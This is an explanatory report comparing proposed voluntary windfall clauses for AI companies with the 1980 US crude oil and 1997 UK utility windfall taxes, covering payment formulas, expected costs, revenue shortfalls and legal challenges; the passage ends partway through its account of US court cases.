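# Do the 1980 US and 1997 UK windfall taxes predict whether AI companies would honour voluntary windfall clauses?

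## What is being compared, and what would count as a prediction?

A windfall clause is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to give away a set share of any extremely large profits it later earns from the technology. A windfall tax is a compulsory levy on gains that lawmakers judge to be unearned or unexpected. Both would move part of an unusual profit from shareholders to the public. Governments have collected windfall taxes, whereas the clause is a recent proposal for profits that no company has yet earned. This report asks whether we can predict how the promise would fare from the two best-known windfall taxes, the 1980 US tax on crude oil and the 1997 UK tax on privatised utilities.

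Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, proposed the clause. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest version. A company that agrees, called the signatory, makes a contract with a distributor, the body that will receive and spend the money. A formula called the windfall function sets the payments, which become large only when the signatory's annual profits pass about 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs owes the money as it would under any other contract.

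AI companies have so far announced looser plans. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, October 2026) reported that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, would commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund if its stockholders approved. A body inside the company would hold those shares, whereas a windfall clause would create a debt to an outside party, who could sue for it. Neither Anthropic nor its rival OpenAI had decided how its wealth-sharing would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

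President Jimmy Carter signed the US tax into law on 2 April 1980. The federal government had held down the price of most domestic oil since 1971, and Carter was lifting the controls while the OPEC cartel of oil-exporting countries kept the world price high. In Carter (1980), *Remarks on Signing Into Law the Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax Act*, he promised to divert "the unearned profits of the American oil companies" to the poor, to public transport and to new sources of energy. Tax Notes (2005) points out that the name is misleading, because the tax was an excise charged on each barrel and had little to do with whether the producer made a profit. Congress repealed it in 1988.

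The UK tax was a one-off charge on companies that Conservative governments had privatised in the 1980s and 1990s, including gas, water and electricity suppliers. The Labour Party proposed it in its 1997 manifesto and introduced it that summer. According to the Institute for Government's *Windfall taxes*, Labour argued that the Conservatives had sold the companies too cheaply, at the expense of taxpayers and customers. The *Finance (No. 2) Act 1997* set the rate at 23% of each company's windfall. According to the Economics Observatory, the government raised £5.2 billion and spent it on a welfare-to-work scheme.

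### What makes a gain a windfall

"Windfall" does not mean the same thing in all three cases. The Congressional Research Service's *The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax of the 1980s* says that US lawmakers in 1979 and 1980 understood it as an "unearned, unanticipated gain in income through no additional effort or expense". The Economics Observatory likewise requires that the extra profit come from a change in the market and not from anything the company did. A later Congressional Research Service report, *Crude Oil Windfall Profits Taxes*, has a broader definition, "excessive, unearned, or unfair gain", and mentions the suggestion that some technology companies have had such gains. For both taxes, lawmakers needed a way to calculate the windfall. The US statute defined "windfall profit" as, in essence, the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price. The UK tax used the difference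 between a value calculated from a company's profits after privatisation and the value at which the government had sold it.

O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall by its size, regardless of luck. An AI company that earned 1% of GWP would presumably have done much to bring that about. It would also have anticipated the gain, since it would have signed a contract about it years before. An oil producer in 1980, by contrast, was getting a higher price for oil it had already found.

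This weakens one of the usual arguments for taking the money. Managers who believe their own work produced the profit may resist handing it over more stubbornly than managers who know that a cartel raised their prices. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the public has paid for much of the groundwork of AI, through basic research and the education of engineers, and may fairly recoup some of that money. Their argument is closer to Labour's 1997 complaint about cheap privatisations than to Carter's complaint about oil prices.

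### Promising before the gain and taxing after it

The other large difference is timing. An earlier, shorter paper also titled *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) describes the promise as "ex ante", meaning that the clause should be in force before any single AI company has a serious prospect of the profits.

An example from the same paper shows why that matters. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of earning a windfall in 2060, and would then owe about $488 billion a year for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, the promise has an expected cost today of about $649 million, only about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. A board could therefore sincerely agree to what looks like a generous charity programme, and its successors could balk at paying what looks like one of the largest bills in corporate history.

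O'Keefe and colleagues warn that delay makes companies less likely to sign, because the clause costs a company more in expectation once it can see the profits coming. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a modelling paper, found that while no developer has a clear lead, some versions of the clause could in theory leave every company better off in expectation.

When a tax comes after the gain, lawmakers know who gained and can estimate how much, and companies cannot avoid the tax by earning less. Adam (2022), in *Is it time for a windfall tax?*, a talk for the Institute for Fiscal Studies, gives this as the economic case for taxing past outcomes. If nothing a company does now can reduce its bill, the tax need not distort its decisions. Chennells (1997), writing in *The windfall tax* when the UK tax was new, said that for this to hold, the government's assurance that it would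 never repeat the tax had to be credible. Companies that expect another such tax may invest less. Another complaint is that changing the rules after the event is unfair. Adam concludes that it is usually better to say in advance how much tax companies will owe in which circumstances, and a windfall clause does roughly that by contract.

"Taxed afterwards" describes the UK case well, but the US case only in part. *They lost the argument, now they must pay the price of their profligacy*, a commentary in The Independent at the time, criticised the UK tax for coming late and preferred a 1981 levy on banks because it was imposed while the banks were still earning the windfall. In the US, much of the taxed oil came from fields that producers had developed under price controls, but the tax fell on oil still in the ground, so producers could respond by pumping less. The Congressional Research Service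 estimated that the tax may have cut domestic output between 1980 and 1988 by 1.2% to 8.0%.

The Carter administration had also announced the tax together with the end of price controls, in April 1979, and many people doubted that Congress would have accepted decontrol without it. In that sense the tax was a condition of the windfall. The industry knew about the tax before most of the money arrived, but did not agree to it.

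### Four decisions

Money reaches the public under a windfall clause only if a company gets four decisions right, possibly decades apart and under different managers.

1. It signs the clause. This goes wrong if the developer closest to a breakthrough declines because the profits have begun to look likely.
2. It stays bound. This goes wrong if a signatory that is short of capital, and up against a rival with no such obligation, persuades the distributor to accept a much smaller percentage.
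3. It keeps its profits within the clause's reach. This goes wrong if the signatory books its AI earnings in a sister company that never signed.
4. It pays. This goes wrong if the signatory admits the profits, receives the bill and fights the distributor in court for ten years.

Strictly, honouring begins with the second of these, because a company that never signed has broken no promise. Signing still belongs on the list because it determines which companies face the other three. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that willingness to sign should fall as the chance of a windfall rises, because managers owe a duty to their shareholders. If they are right, every signatory could keep its word and the public could still receive nothing, because the company that earned the windfall had not signed.

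Whether a company stays bound by its promise is also easy to misjudge, because the parties can agree to replace the promise with a weaker one. Such a renegotiation is not a breach, so a court would find nothing wrong with it and a count of broken promises would miss it.

Moving profits out of reach and refusing to pay can cost the public the same amount, but they call for different remedies. Careful drafting can prevent much of the profit shifting, for instance by making the clause cover a signatory's whole corporate group. Whether a company can refuse to pay depends on its power. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company that owed this much would by definition be one of the most powerful agents in the world, and that it might, among other things, try to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers.

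The four decisions form a chain, so the chance that the money arrives is a product:

P(money arrives) = P(signs) × P(stays bound, having signed) × P(keeps profits in reach, still bound) × P(pays what it owes)

If each of the four factors were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, their product would be about 41%. Proof that large companies nearly always pay an undisputed bill would raise the last factor close to 100%, but it wouldn't change the other three, so the product would still be only about 51%.

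Taxpayers never make the first two decisions. Under the 1997 Act, every company that met the statutory description on 2 July 1997 owed the tax. The 1980 tax applied to all domestic crude oil that Congress had not exempted. No oil producer or utility had to sign an agreement to become liable, and none could negotiate its own release.

### What a precedent needs

A past event supports a prediction to the extent that it would have been less likely if the prediction were false. A utility that paid its 1997 windfall tax in full might have had directors who felt bound to share their good fortune, or directors who resented the tax but did not want to defy the Inland Revenue. Both kinds of company were about equally likely to pay, so the payment is very weak evidence of which kind the utility was, and that difference matters when predicting whether a company would keep a voluntary promise.

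A tax can predict how a windfall clause would fare only if the two are alike in the respects that drive the result, including the companies involved and their incentives. Adam notes that North Sea oil and gas cannot move, so a high tax there does not send the business abroad. A forecast for AI companies depends partly on how far the same is true of them. It also depends on what a company loses by complying and what it risks by refusing. Complying may put it at a disadvantage if rivals have not made the same promise or do not keep it. A lone signatory is therefore in a different position from a company taxed along with the rest of its class.

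The decision itself also has to be similar. An employee whose employer deducts income tax from every pay packet has a perfect record as a taxpayer. That record doesn't help predict whether the employee would keep a pledge to give a tenth of a future inheritance to charity, even though the person is the same and money is at stake in both cases.

A precedent can pass this test for one decision and fail it for another. For example, what companies did to reduce their tax bills might help predict the third decision but not the first. The same test applies to the precedents O'Keefe and colleagues draw from corporate giving, sovereign wealth funds and billionaires' pledges.

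### Three possible answers

The most pessimistic reading of the two taxes is that windfall pledges would fail, because if companies fought and avoided levies backed by the full power of a state, they would be even less likely to comply with a private contract. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that compliance with a tax might be higher than compliance with the clause. But this reading holds only if the taxes disappointed because of how companies behaved, which takes some care to establish. The US tax raised about $80 billion before offsets, against a projected $393 billion, but the Congressional Research Service attributes the overestimate to oil price forecasts that proved far too high, and a shortfall with that cause is not evidence that companies were unwilling to pay.

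The UK government collected £5.2 billion in windfall tax from the utilities, even though they were large companies with good lawyers. A more hopeful reading is that the practical difficulties of measuring and collecting money under a windfall clause can therefore be solved too. This follows only if the clause's distributor could have whatever made collection work in 1997, whether that was a tax base fixed in the past or a revenue authority to enforce the bill.

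The taxes may also be poor evidence about pledges in either direction, because their results depended on compulsion, while companies enter a pledge voluntarily. The case for this third answer is weaker if oil producers and utilities had real choices like those a signatory would have, especially over where to report their profits and how hard to contest what they owed.

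## How would an AI windfall clause work?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was the first to propose a windfall clause, according to *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. O'Keefe and colleagues developed the idea in a 2020 report. OpenAI, which might one day owe money under such a clause, helped fund the report, and O'Keefe gave an OpenAI address for correspondence. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote of the clause that they were "not very confident that, all things considered, it ought to be adopted", and they offered their numbers as a proof of concept for others to improve.

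### Six aims for the formula

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the windfall function to meet six aims:

- Transparency: outsiders should find it easy to check what a signatory owes and whether it has paid. Clear terms prevent expensive disputes, and courts are more likely to enforce them.
- Scale-sensitivity: the debt should depend on the size of the world economy at the time. A profit that looks enormous today might look modest after decades of fast growth.
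- Adequacy: the payments should be large enough to make a real difference to the problems behind the proposal, such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality.
- Pre-windfall commitment: a signatory should begin paying small sums well before it earns a windfall.
- Incentive alignment: a company should always keep more money by earning more, so that it has no reason to hold its profits down.
- Competitiveness: the payments should not leave a signatory unable to keep up with companies that never signed.

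The payments need to be large enough to be adequate but small enough to keep the company competitive. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore keep them tiny until a company is so profitable that it is very unlikely to be losing to its rivals.

The small early payments are meant to get the company used to paying and to push the distributor to set up its procedures while little money is at stake. They would also help in court, because a company that had paid under the clause for years would struggle to argue that it never meant to be bound.

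### The brackets

The illustrative function works like a progressive income tax. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its own bracket.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Rate on the profit in this bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

"Profit" here means the whole corporate group's income before tax, from AI and everything else. The GWP figure would come from an outside body such as the World Bank. For a company whose profit is p% of GWP, where p lies between 1 and 10, the amount owed as a percentage of GWP is:

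(0.01 × 0.9) + 0.20 × (p − 1)

At 2% of GWP this comes to 0.209% of GWP, or a little over a tenth of the company's profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues also give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when an OECD forecast puts GWP at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). That profit would be nearly 1.9% of GWP.

- On the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of GWP, it owes nothing.
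- On the next $2.412 trillion, which takes it up to 1% of GWP, it owes 1%, or $24.12 billion.
- On the remaining $2.32 trillion it owes 20%, or $464 billion.

The total is $488.12 billion. About 95% of that comes from the profit above 1% of GWP, so the total depends heavily on the GWP forecast. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the OECD forecast they use may leave out the effect of advanced AI on growth. Because the clause's thresholds are shares of GWP, a company would owe less on a given profit the more AI enlarged the whole economy. If AI had raised GWP to $500 trillion, the same $5 trillion profit would be 1% of GWP and the company would owe $45 billion.

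The rates follow familiar benchmarks. A typical large American company already gives about 1% of its profits to charity, and 20% is slightly below the usual rate of corporation tax. The 50% rate is for a situation that O'Keefe and colleagues find hard to imagine. A company with a 20% profit margin would need to take in half of the world's revenue to reach that rate.

The function aligns incentives in the narrow sense that a company above 1% of GWP still keeps 80 cents of every extra dollar before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that because the total bill rises smoothly, there is no obvious moment to start evading it. Hiding a dollar of profit saves a company one cent just below the 1% line but twenty cents just above it, and everyone knows in advance where that line is.

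### What the promise costs on the day of signing

The expected cost of about $649 million comes from a short calculation:

1. The company would owe $488.12 billion a year for ever, starting in 2060. O'Keefe and colleagues chose that year from AI researchers' forecasts of when AI would outperform people at all economically relevant tasks.
2. Each year of delay takes 10% off the value of a payment, roughly the cost of capital for an internet software company. An endless series of payments is then worth ten times the yearly amount when it begins (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to 10), which is $4.88 trillion in 2060.
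3. The 41 years from 2019 to 2060 shrink that sum to about 1.3% of itself, or $64.9 billion.
4. A 1% chance of ever having to pay brings it down to $649 million.

With n as the number of years between signing and the first payment, the formula is:

expected cost = chance of a windfall × yearly payment × 10 × 0.9ⁿ

Discounting at 10% usually means dividing by 1.1 for each year instead of multiplying by 0.9. That gives about $1.08 billion, which is two-thirds higher but still affordable for a large company.

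The chance and the date matter much more. Raising the chance from 1% to 10% multiplies the cost by ten. Bringing the first payment forward from 2060 to 2035 multiplies it by about 14, because it removes 25 years of discounting. The table applies the original method to a company that signs in 2019 and to one that signs in 2026, with the yearly payment held at $488 billion in 2010 dollars.

| Year of signing | First payment | Cost at a 1% chance | Cost at a 10% chance |
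|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2060 | $0.65 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2019 | 2035 | $9.0 billion | $90 billion |
| 2026 | 2060 | $1.4 billion | $13.6 billion |
| 2026 | 2035 | $18.9 billion | $189 billion |

The figures for 2035 are somewhat too high because the world economy will be smaller then than in 2060, so a windfall of the same relative size would be smaller too. In an economy of about $110 trillion, roughly today's size, the payment would be about $200 billion a year. A company that signed in 2026 with a 10% chance of owing that from 2035 would take on an expected cost of about $78 billion. That is about half of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

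The cost also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 5% instead of 10%, the original promise would have cost nearly $12 billion in 2019, with the chance still at 1% and the date still 2060.

10% and 2035 may not be the right numbers for a particular company. But the claim that a windfall clause is cheap was about 2019, and it fails for any company that thinks it has a real chance of earning windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on a low expected cost both to argue that directors may lawfully sign and to predict that goodwill from customers, easier recruitment and a lower risk of hostile regulation would repay the company.

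O'Keefe and colleagues give two replies to the objection that a promise can't cost a company almost nothing and still be very valuable to the public. First, some of the benefits don't require a payment, since people may worry less about AI if they know they'd share in its profits. Second, shareholders and the public should discount the future differently. Shareholders discount a bill due in 2060 as they would any distant debt, whereas a permanent concentration of wealth and power is about as bad for the world whether it begins in 2040 or 2060. The second reply works best when the windfall is decades away, because discounting doesn't make a bill due in nine years look small to shareholders.

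### Who would owe money today

When O'Keefe and colleagues were writing, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the clause. Apple, the most profitable technology company in 2018, earned profits equal to about 0.06% of gross world product.

*The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti's 2026 proposal to revise the clause, puts 1% of GWP at about $1.1 trillion. On that estimate, a company would start paying at the 1% rate when its profit reached $110 billion, and at the 20% rate when it reached $1.1 trillion.

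Nvidia, which designs most of its products for AI data centres, has passed the lower of those lines. Nvidia (2026) reported a pre-tax profit of $141.45 billion for the year to 25 January 2026. If it had signed, it would have owed 1% of the $31.5 billion above the line, or about $315 million. The exact amount depends on the estimate of GWP, but Nvidia would have owed something at any figure below $141 trillion.

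Nvidia's profits have since grown quickly. It earned another $141.41 billion before tax in the six months to 26 July 2026, bringing its twelve-month total to about $230 billion, or 0.21% of GWP. It would owe about $1.2 billion on that. About $31 billion of the profit came from gains on its shares in other companies, but it would be well over the threshold without them. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier.

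Anthropic would owe nothing. Nolan reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026. The net loss was $23.3 billion for the quarter and $104.04 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*. The nine-month loss is about three times the company's revenue, but $21.9 billion of the third-quarter loss came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), which also gives an adjusted net profit of $3.167 billion. Nolan explains that the notes were rising in value. Investors can exchange such notes for shares, so the notes tend to become a larger liability on paper as the company becomes more valuable.

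When Reuters published *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms* (2026) in June, OpenAI had filed only confidentially to go public. OpenAI would owe nothing under the clause until it earned more than $110 billion a year before tax, and its earnings are far below that.

Google's parent, Alphabet, is the AI developer most likely to owe something. Caijing put Google's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $127.58 billion. At that pace, Alphabet would cross the threshold if its pre-tax profit were about 22% of revenue, and its margin has usually been higher. It would probably owe a small sum, at the 1% rate.

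No company is close to a windfall in the full sense. Nvidia's profit over those twelve months would have to grow nearly fivefold to reach $1.1 trillion. If it doubled every year, it would get there in a little over two years, but Nvidia's customers would have to fund that growth. Nolan reports that Anthropic, for example, has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure.

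Those commitments suggest that a chipmaker could reach 1% of GWP before a company whose main business is AI models. The Windfall Trust, an organisation that works on how to share the gains from AI, raises the same possibility about plans for the public to own part of the AI industry. Its *How Trump and Sanders would take AI stocks* considers what would happen if the profits went to the developers' suppliers or to the businesses that use AI. The gains might also go largely to consumers through cheap services, in which case there would be no windfall profit to share. A clause that only Anthropic and OpenAI had signed would collect nothing in any of these cases, even if both companies kept their word.

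The 2020 definitions allow a wider group of signatories, because they cover any company that "builds or utilizes" AI capable of producing a windfall. Nvidia publishes its own AI models and would easily qualify. Its reason for signing is less clear, because it would now have to start paying immediately.

### Shares, market value and other variants

Anthropic's accounts show how poorly pre-tax profit can track a company's success. O'Keefe and colleagues describe several alternatives, some of which would avoid this problem.

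One option is to use the company's market value as the trigger. Managers can make profits look small by spending heavily or choosing favourable accounting methods, but they can't easily push down the share price without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe a large payment in a year when it made no profit. A developer that spends everything it earns on computing power might have to borrow or sell shares to pay.

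A company short of cash could pay in shares. Once its profits or market value passed a set level, it would create new shares and give them to a non-profit. If it had 100 shares and issued 25 more, the non-profit would own a fifth of the company and receive a fifth of all later dividends. The existing shareholders would bear the cost, because each of their shares would represent a smaller part of the business. Anthropic's planned public benefit fund is similar, except that its funding wouldn't depend on a windfall.

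A company could set up the same transfer in advance with contingent convertible bonds. The non-profit would receive the bonds when the company signed the clause, and could convert them into shares only if a windfall arrived. It could then exercise its claim itself, whereas a promise to issue shares in 2050 would depend on the managers of 2050 to act. O'Keefe and colleagues don't spell out this advantage.

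O'Keefe and colleagues also like payment in shares because it might help a signatory to raise money. Investors may prefer companies that haven't promised to give away part of their future profits. If the clause pays out in ordinary shares, the company can sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on the profits. But the more preferred shares the company sells, the less remains for the non-profit, so the clause would need to limit how many it can sell. The non-profit's shares would carry no votes, and the company might have to amend its charter to create them.

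Another variant caps what each investor can receive and sends the rest to the public, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it limited its first investors to 100 times their investment. This addresses the worry that a few shareholders will become extremely rich, but shareholders who reach the cap can gain nothing more from the company's success.

The terms could also depend on a company's prospects when it signs, with smaller obligations for companies that are more likely to earn a windfall. This could leave the clause with little value, although it seems fair because it evens out the expected cost. Suppose a company signing in 2026 has a 10% chance of a windfall from 2035 and will accept the same expected cost as the company in the original example, $649 million. It could promise only about $1.7 billion a year, compared with $488 billion. The companies most likely to earn a windfall would promise the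 least, so the public would depend on the windfall going to a company that had seemed unlikely to earn one.

Finally, the clause has to fit alongside ordinary taxes. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively suggest that a suitable tax on the windfall should replace the payments, so that a signatory doesn't pay twice. By "suitable" they mean something like a well-designed global tax rather than a hasty national one. Since no one can specify decades ahead which taxes would qualify, they would let signatories apply to an independent body for release. A company facing a bill of $488 billion would have a strong incentive to lobby that body.

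### Revisions since 2020

Valenti, a product manager with no training in economics, writes in an introduction to *The Intelligence Dividend* that the clause "has mostly sat on the shelf", and invites readers to find flaws in a new version. Under this version, companies would pay 1% of profits above 0.25% of gross world product, 10% above 0.5% and 25% above 1%. Companies could adopt it voluntarily at first, and governments could later make it law.

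Payments would start later than in the 2020 version but rise faster. On a $5 trillion profit in a $268 trillion economy, Valenti's rates would produce a bill of about $721 billion, nearly 50% more than the 2020 version would. Valenti still counts all profits, so that no one has to decide which came from AI.

Valenti also writes that no company is near the first threshold, about $275 billion, and that crossing it would be evidence that transformative AI had arrived. Nvidia's results contradict the first claim and cast doubt on the second. Its profit for the year to July was more than four-fifths of the threshold, and four quarters like the one that ended in October would take it over. A company can apparently earn that much by selling the equipment for an AI boom, before anyone knows how profitable the AI itself will be.

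The Windfall Trust has concentrated instead on how to distribute the money and how governments could respond. The 2020 report used the Trust's name for one of its three sketches of how to distribute the money. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, the idea is a fund that belongs to all of humanity, in which everyone born would have a share. A windfall clause might supply the money. The Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents a guide to possible responses for policymakers who have no plan for a large economic disruption.

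In 2026, American politicians took up the idea of payment in shares. Reuters reported in June that President Donald Trump was looking for ways to give the public a stake in leading AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to make payment in shares compulsory, drawing on an article by the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. The article proposes a one-time tax that AI developers would pay in shares, which a public fund would hold. According to the Windfall Trust's summary of their argument, such a tax needs no cash from the company and also reaches foreign investors and companies with unusual structures. It would therefore work on a developer like Anthropic, from which a levy on profits would currently raise nothing.

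The Trust has several reservations. Only Americans would benefit, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues count worldwide distribution among the clause's main advantages over a tax. A government that owned part of one developer might protect it from regulation or competitors. Investors who had seen a government take shares once might leave before it did so again. Chennells had a similar worry about the British tax in 1997.

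## How did the 1980 US oil tax work, and how was it contested and avoided?

In early 1979, American oil producers sold similar oil at three different prices. According to the Congressional Research Service, "old" oil, from properties in production before 1973, sold for $5.86 a barrel, and oil from newer properties sold for $13.06. Producers sold about 3 million barrels a day of each. Another 2.6 million barrels a day, including Alaskan oil and the output of nearly exhausted wells, was exempt from price controls and sold for about $18.50. Regulators had created these categories to set prices, but a year later the same categories largely determined how much tax a producer owed.

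### A levy in return for decontrol

Carter could lift the controls on his own authority, but a later surge in prices might bring them back. Treasury Secretary Michael Blumenthal used this risk to argue for the tax, telling a House committee that without a permanent tax, another surge "may compel a return to regulation" (Smith 1982, *Applying the Energy Property Concept Under the Windfall Profit Tax*). Producers would in effect give up part of the gain to make the rest more secure. Congressional staff expected decontrol to add about $1 trillion to the industry's revenue between 1980 and 1990. Governments were to receive about half of that through all taxes combined, and the industry was to keep the rest.

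Carter also wanted to lock the proceeds into a trust fund, but Congress chose an allocation formula that bound nobody.

Congressional staff estimated that a much simpler tax, 10% of gross oil income, would raise about as much as the bill then before the House. Blumenthal objected that a flat tax would treat oil from old fields the same as oil from wells drilled because of decontrol, and the administration wanted to tax only the "true windfall".

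According to a Justice Department brief, the President and Congress evidently chose to tax each barrel, rather than the rise in company-wide income, to simplify enforcement. Auditors would not have to work out how much of an oil company's profit came from its wells and how much from its refineries or petrol stations. But they would have to know what kind of oil each barrel contained, and for that Congress borrowed definitions from the price-control system, which Blumenthal had called a "bureaucratic nightmare".

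The 1980 tax was an excise on the part of the oil price above a fixed base, and a producer's costs affected it only in one special case. Its legal character was disputed in New Jersey, where oil companies wanted to deduct it from their state taxable income. State law allowed no deduction for a federal tax "on or measured by profits or income", and the state's highest court decided that the windfall tax was such a tax, according to a later U.S. Supreme Court opinion.

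### The tax on one barrel

Congress set the highest rates on oil that companies would probably pump anyway and the lowest on oil that they might leave in the ground without a good price. Independent producers paid lower rates than integrated companies, which refine and sell oil as well as pump it, but only on their first 1,000 barrels a day. The last column of the table applies the integrated companies' rates to a barrel at the average world price in 1980, $32.37.

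| Tier | Type of oil | Integrated companies | Independents | Base price in 1980 | Tax on a $32.37 barrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Most oil from reservoirs productive before 1979 | 70% | 50% | $12.81 | $13.69 |
| II | Oil from "stripper" wells, which yield 10 barrels a day or less, and from a federal reserve | 60% | 30% | $15.20 | $10.30 |
| III | Newly discovered oil, heavy oil, and extra oil recovered with steam, gas or chemicals | 30% | 30% | $16.55 | $4.75 |

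The formula was:

tax per barrel = rate × (selling price − base price − state tax adjustment)

The base price rose with inflation. The state tax adjustment, usually small, deducted the part of a state's own oil tax that fell on the windfall. Before this adjustment, the tax on the Tier I barrel was 70% of $19.56, or $13.69, and the tax on the newly discovered barrel was 30% of $15.82, or $4.75. A producer who could move a field of 1,000 barrels a day from Tier I to Tier III would have saved about $3.3 million a year.

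Even at the highest rate, the producer kept $18.68, more than three times the controlled price of old oil. Producers could also deduct the tax from their taxable income, so the $13.69 tax cost a company paying income tax at 46% about $7.39.

Tier II fits the idea of a bargain less well. Stripper oil had been free of price controls since 1976, so its owners paid the new tax without gaining anything from decontrol. They did gain from the rise in the world price, which Carter also counted as a windfall. Smith reports that the price of stripper oil rose from $14.55 to $36.02 in the year to January 1980.

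Congress limited the taxable windfall to 90% of the net income from a barrel so that the tax alone could not turn a profitable barrel into a loss. If the $32.37 barrel cost $20 to produce, its net income was $12.37, so the taxable windfall could be no more than $11.13, and the tax at 70% fell from $13.69 to $7.79. The Congressional Research Service describes the limit as a cap on the tax itself, but the tax authorities and GAO, Congress's audit office, applied it to the windfall before multiplying by the tax rate.

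For most producers, the first purchaser of the oil, usually a refiner, deducted the tax from the price it paid and sent the money to the government. A windfall clause has no equivalent arrangement. GAO counted about a million producers, including every landowner with a share in a well, but only 500 to 600 first purchasers. Large refiners had to deposit the tax twice a month. About 18,000 operators, the firms that ran the wells, told the purchasers which tier each barrel belonged to. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore had few payers to monitor but depended on what thousands of operators reported.

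The tax was designed to be temporary. Its phase-out would begin once it had raised $227.3 billion after offsets, but no earlier than January 1988 and no later than January 1991. Each producer's bill would then fall by about 3% a month, reaching zero after 33 months.

### Revenue and the forecast

The tax never came close to that target. The table gives the Congressional Research Service's figures by fiscal year, in billions of dollars.

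| Fiscal year | Projected gross revenue | Actual gross revenue | Estimated net revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| 1981 | 21.0 | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| 1982 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 10.8 |
| 1983 | 35.1 | 15.7 | 7.6 |
| 1984 | 37.1 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 1985 | 39.5 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 1986 | 40.9 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| 1987 | 52.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1988 | 44.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1989 | 46.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1990 | 48.5 | −0.1 | not available |
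| Total | 392.9 | 80.1 | 37.8 |

The apparent recovery in 1986, when oil prices collapsed, may come from late payments or from a change in the source of the figures that year.

Less than half of the gross revenue was new money for the government. Companies deducted the tax from their taxable income, which reduced income tax revenue by an estimated $36.7 billion. Another $5.5 billion was tax on the government's own share of oil from federal land, which the government in effect paid to itself.

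The Congressional Research Service gives the forecast net revenue as $175 billion in its summary but $223 billion in its main text. The larger figure, which is the gross projection minus $170 billion of lost income tax, fits better with the Act's $227.3 billion target. The tax brought in about 17% of the $223 billion forecast.

Revenue fell after 1982 for several reasons, which are not quite the same as the reasons it missed the forecast. Figures in Chung's *Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax, 1985*, an IRS statistical report, allow a rough comparison of the causes of the fall for Tier I oil. In the last quarter of 1985, a barrel taxed at 70% sold for $25.93 on average, and inflation had raised its base price to $18.34. Its taxable windfall had shrunk from $19.56 in 1980 to $7.29. The lower selling price accounts for $6.44 of that drop, the higher base price for $5.53, and the state tax adjustment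 for the remaining 30 cents.

By the end of 1985, the average base price for newly discovered oil exceeded the average selling price. The tax on that oil came to about three cents a barrel, and was owed only because some of it still sold above its base price. Production was also shifting away from the heavily taxed Tier I as old fields declined. Tier III's share of the oil reported on tax returns grew to 43% by the last quarter of 1985, almost as much as Tier I's. Lower domestic output also reduced revenue.

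Forecasters knew the base price would rise with inflation, because the Act required it, but they did not foresee the fall in oil prices. In 1979 some analysts expected $50 to $60 a barrel or more by 1985. At $55, the tax on a Tier I barrel would have been about $25.70 that year, nearly five times the actual $5.30. The revenue forecast would therefore have been badly wrong even if every company had paid in full and on time.

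Tax relief made a smaller difference. In 1981 Congress reduced the rate on newly discovered oil in stages, exempted stripper oil produced by independents from 1983, and gave landowners who received royalties first a credit and then an exemption for a few barrels a day. The Congressional Research Service does not estimate the cost of these changes, but Chung's figures allow a rough estimate for the two exemptions. Returns for the last quarter of 1985 listed 40.3 million barrels of exempt stripper oil and 10.1 million barrels of exempt royalty oil. At the average rate per barrel on similar oil that was still taxed, the tax on those barrels would have been about $90 million, or 7% of the tax due that quarter. The exemptions would have cost more per barrel in 1983, when prices were higher, and the returns may not have listed all the exempt oil. They still look minor beside a shortfall of $34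 billion in fiscal 1985.

### Challenges in court

Six months after the Act passed, a group of independent producers and royalty owners sued for a refund. They argued that the tax violated the constitutional requirement that federal excises be "uniform throughout the United States", because Congress had exempted oil from most of northern Alaska. In 1982 a federal court in Wyoming agreed that Congress could not define an exemption geographically. It also held that the rest of the Act could not stand without the exemption, so it struck down the entire tax.

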